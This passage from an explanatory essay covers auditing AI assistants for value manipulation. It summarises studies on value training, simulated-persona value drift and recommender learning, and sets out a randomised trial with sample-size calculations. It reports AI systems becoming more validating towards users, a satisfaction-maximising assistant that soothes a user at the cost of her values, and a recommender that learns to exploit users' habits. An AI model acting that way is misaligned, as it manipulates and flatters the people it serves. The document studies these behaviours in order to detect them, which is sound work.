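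Compared with the best option, the adverts cost her £100 a month and doing nothing costs her £20. By this measure, the AI partly overrides her values just by failing to help. An auditor looking for manipulation would do better to measure from inaction, so that doing nothing counts as zero and the adverts cost her £80.

### The values a trained system acts on

Training a system to express one value can change others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) took eight openly available language models and trained separate versions of each to express 15 values, including honesty, empathy, fairness and, for comparison, deception and violence. For each value, they collected pairs of replies in which only one expressed it, trained the model to prefer that reply, and then also instructed the model to express the value.

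Training and instruction together worked best, although the models still expressed the chosen value in only 19% to 56% of their replies on average. Whichever value the researchers chose, the models also became more empathetic and validating towards users. Training in positive values such as honesty made them refuse more harmful requests. Training in creativity made them refuse fewer, and had a worse effect on refusals than training in violence or deception.

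The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed all this. The increase in validation is especially relevant to a satisfaction maximiser. A developer could train an assistant to be fair, confirm that it had become fairer, and not notice that it had also become more validating, like the assistant that soothed Alice.

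The values themselves may not have caused the increase. Training in deception also made models more validating, so the cause may have been something common to all the training data. Arora and colleagues compared each trained model with the original. Also comparing it with models trained on a random selection of the same replies would help to separate these explanations.

They also used other AI models to label values and judge replies. When people checked samples of the training data, they found the intended value in about 77% of cases on average, but in only 38% for empathy. The trained models were small by current standards, so these effects may differ in size in leading systems. Auditors should still measure a wide range of behaviour before and after training.

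Checking that a system's values stay constant is not enough either. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, had three language models play about 1,200 people with profiles based on real answers to the World Values Survey. Each simulated person had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The simulated people then repeatedly discussed topics such as the retirement age.

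By the stricter of two criteria, only 1.9% to 6.4% of these simulated people drifted from the values they expressed in their first two conversations. But more than half had not expressed their assigned values in those conversations. The assigned profiles made 10% of the population both traditional and concerned with survival. By the end, that share was 18%, 37% or 39%, depending on the model. The share with moderate values on both scales fell from 20% to between 7% and 13%.

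An auditor who looked only for individual drift would have approved a badly distorted population. The low drift figures may also understate drift, because the researchers compared each person's first two conversations with a full history that included those two. Each person had about six conversations, so a change in the last one could easily have had little effect on the overall judgement.

This also matters for auditors who use language models to simulate people. They should compare the simulated population with survey data before drawing conclusions from it. In a smaller test, removing details such as age and religion from the profiles raised the share of simulated people who expressed their assigned values from 44% to 71% for GPT-4o, but helped much less for the smallest model. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would have to check.

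A system that passes an audit at launch can also get worse as it learns. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, a video recommender initially given information only about users' preferences did them less harm than one given information only about their irrational habits. But as the first recommender observed which videos people finished, it learned to exploit their habits too, and its choices became worse for them. Auditors therefore need to repeat their tests while the system is in use.

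### A trial with real users

To find out whether a system changes people's values, the auditor has to measure those values. Suppose a company plans to release an assistant that gives everyday advice. The auditor recruits volunteers and gives a randomly chosen half the assistant for four weeks. The others spend the same amount of time on the same tasks with an ordinary search engine. Everyone fills in a values questionnaire before the trial, on its last day, and eight weeks later.

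The experiment by Rahman and colleagues is a useful template for an audit, though its sessions typically lasted only half an hour. They told participants that the study was about giving advice and explained its real purpose at the end, which makes it harder for people to give the answers they think the researchers want. They also corrected for how highly each person rates values overall.

The trial has to be large enough to detect a small effect. A reasonable target is a difference of 0.2 standard deviations (d = 0.2), or about 0.17 points on Rahman and colleagues' main measure. This is a small change for one person, but if scores follow a bell curve, it raises the share of people scoring more than one standard deviation above the original mean from 16% to 21%, which is a lot of people if the assistant has millions of users.

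To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390 people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 50 people per group, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a simple comparison would detect an effect this small only about 17% of the time.

If a quarter of the volunteers drop out, the auditor has to start with 520 per group. Adjusting for people's first answers could reduce the number needed. For example, if the first and last scores had a correlation of 0.7, about 200 per group would be enough, but the auditor may not know the correlation in advance.

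Average scores on the three parts of Rahman and colleagues' questionnaire differed by up to 0.37 points, more than twice the effect the auditor is looking for. The auditor must therefore vary the order of the parts from person to person, to avoid mistaking a difference between parts for a change in values.

### What would count as failure

The auditor should decide what counts as failure before the trial starts. One sensible rule is that the assistant fails if, eight weeks after the trial, its users still clearly differ from the control group in ways that make them easier to satisfy. The rule should exempt changes that people asked for at the beginning, such as learning to enjoy exercise. A temporary difference still deserves a warning, since it may have affected lasting decisions.

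A trial can fail to find a difference without the result counting as a pass. With 390 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations. If the measured difference is 0.05, the plausible range runs from −0.09 to 0.19, so the auditor can reasonably rule out an effect of 0.2. If it is 0.10, the range runs from −0.04 to 0.24, so the auditor cannot rule out that effect.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If the assistant made half its users more ambitious and the other half less so, the average might not change. The auditor should therefore compare the full distribution of answers in each group. However, Rahman and colleagues warn that a trial large enough to detect a change in the average can still miss a change in the spread.

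The questionnaire might also miss increased deference, because people can go on rating independence highly while letting the assistant make their decisions. At the end of the trial, the auditor could have the assistant recommend one option to a random half of each group and the opposite option to the other half. The choice should concern what matters to people, since following a reliable adviser about facts is often sensible. If regular users follow the recommendation much more often than the control group, whichever option it favours, the assistant has probably made them more deferential.

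Users' impressions of an assistant are a poor guide to whether it has changed their values, though they would be much cheaper to collect. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants rated their chatbots on seven measures, including intelligence, likeability and moral trustworthiness. Together, these ratings explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far participants' values shifted, a result that could easily have arisen by chance. A larger study might find a weak connection, but a developer could not use such ratings to tell whose values had changed.

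Asking people whether they have changed for the better would not solve the problem, because Alice would give the top rating to the assistant that soothed her. To see what she had stopped caring about, the auditor would need her answers from before she used it. To see whether the assistant caused the change, the auditor would also need answers from similar people who never used it.
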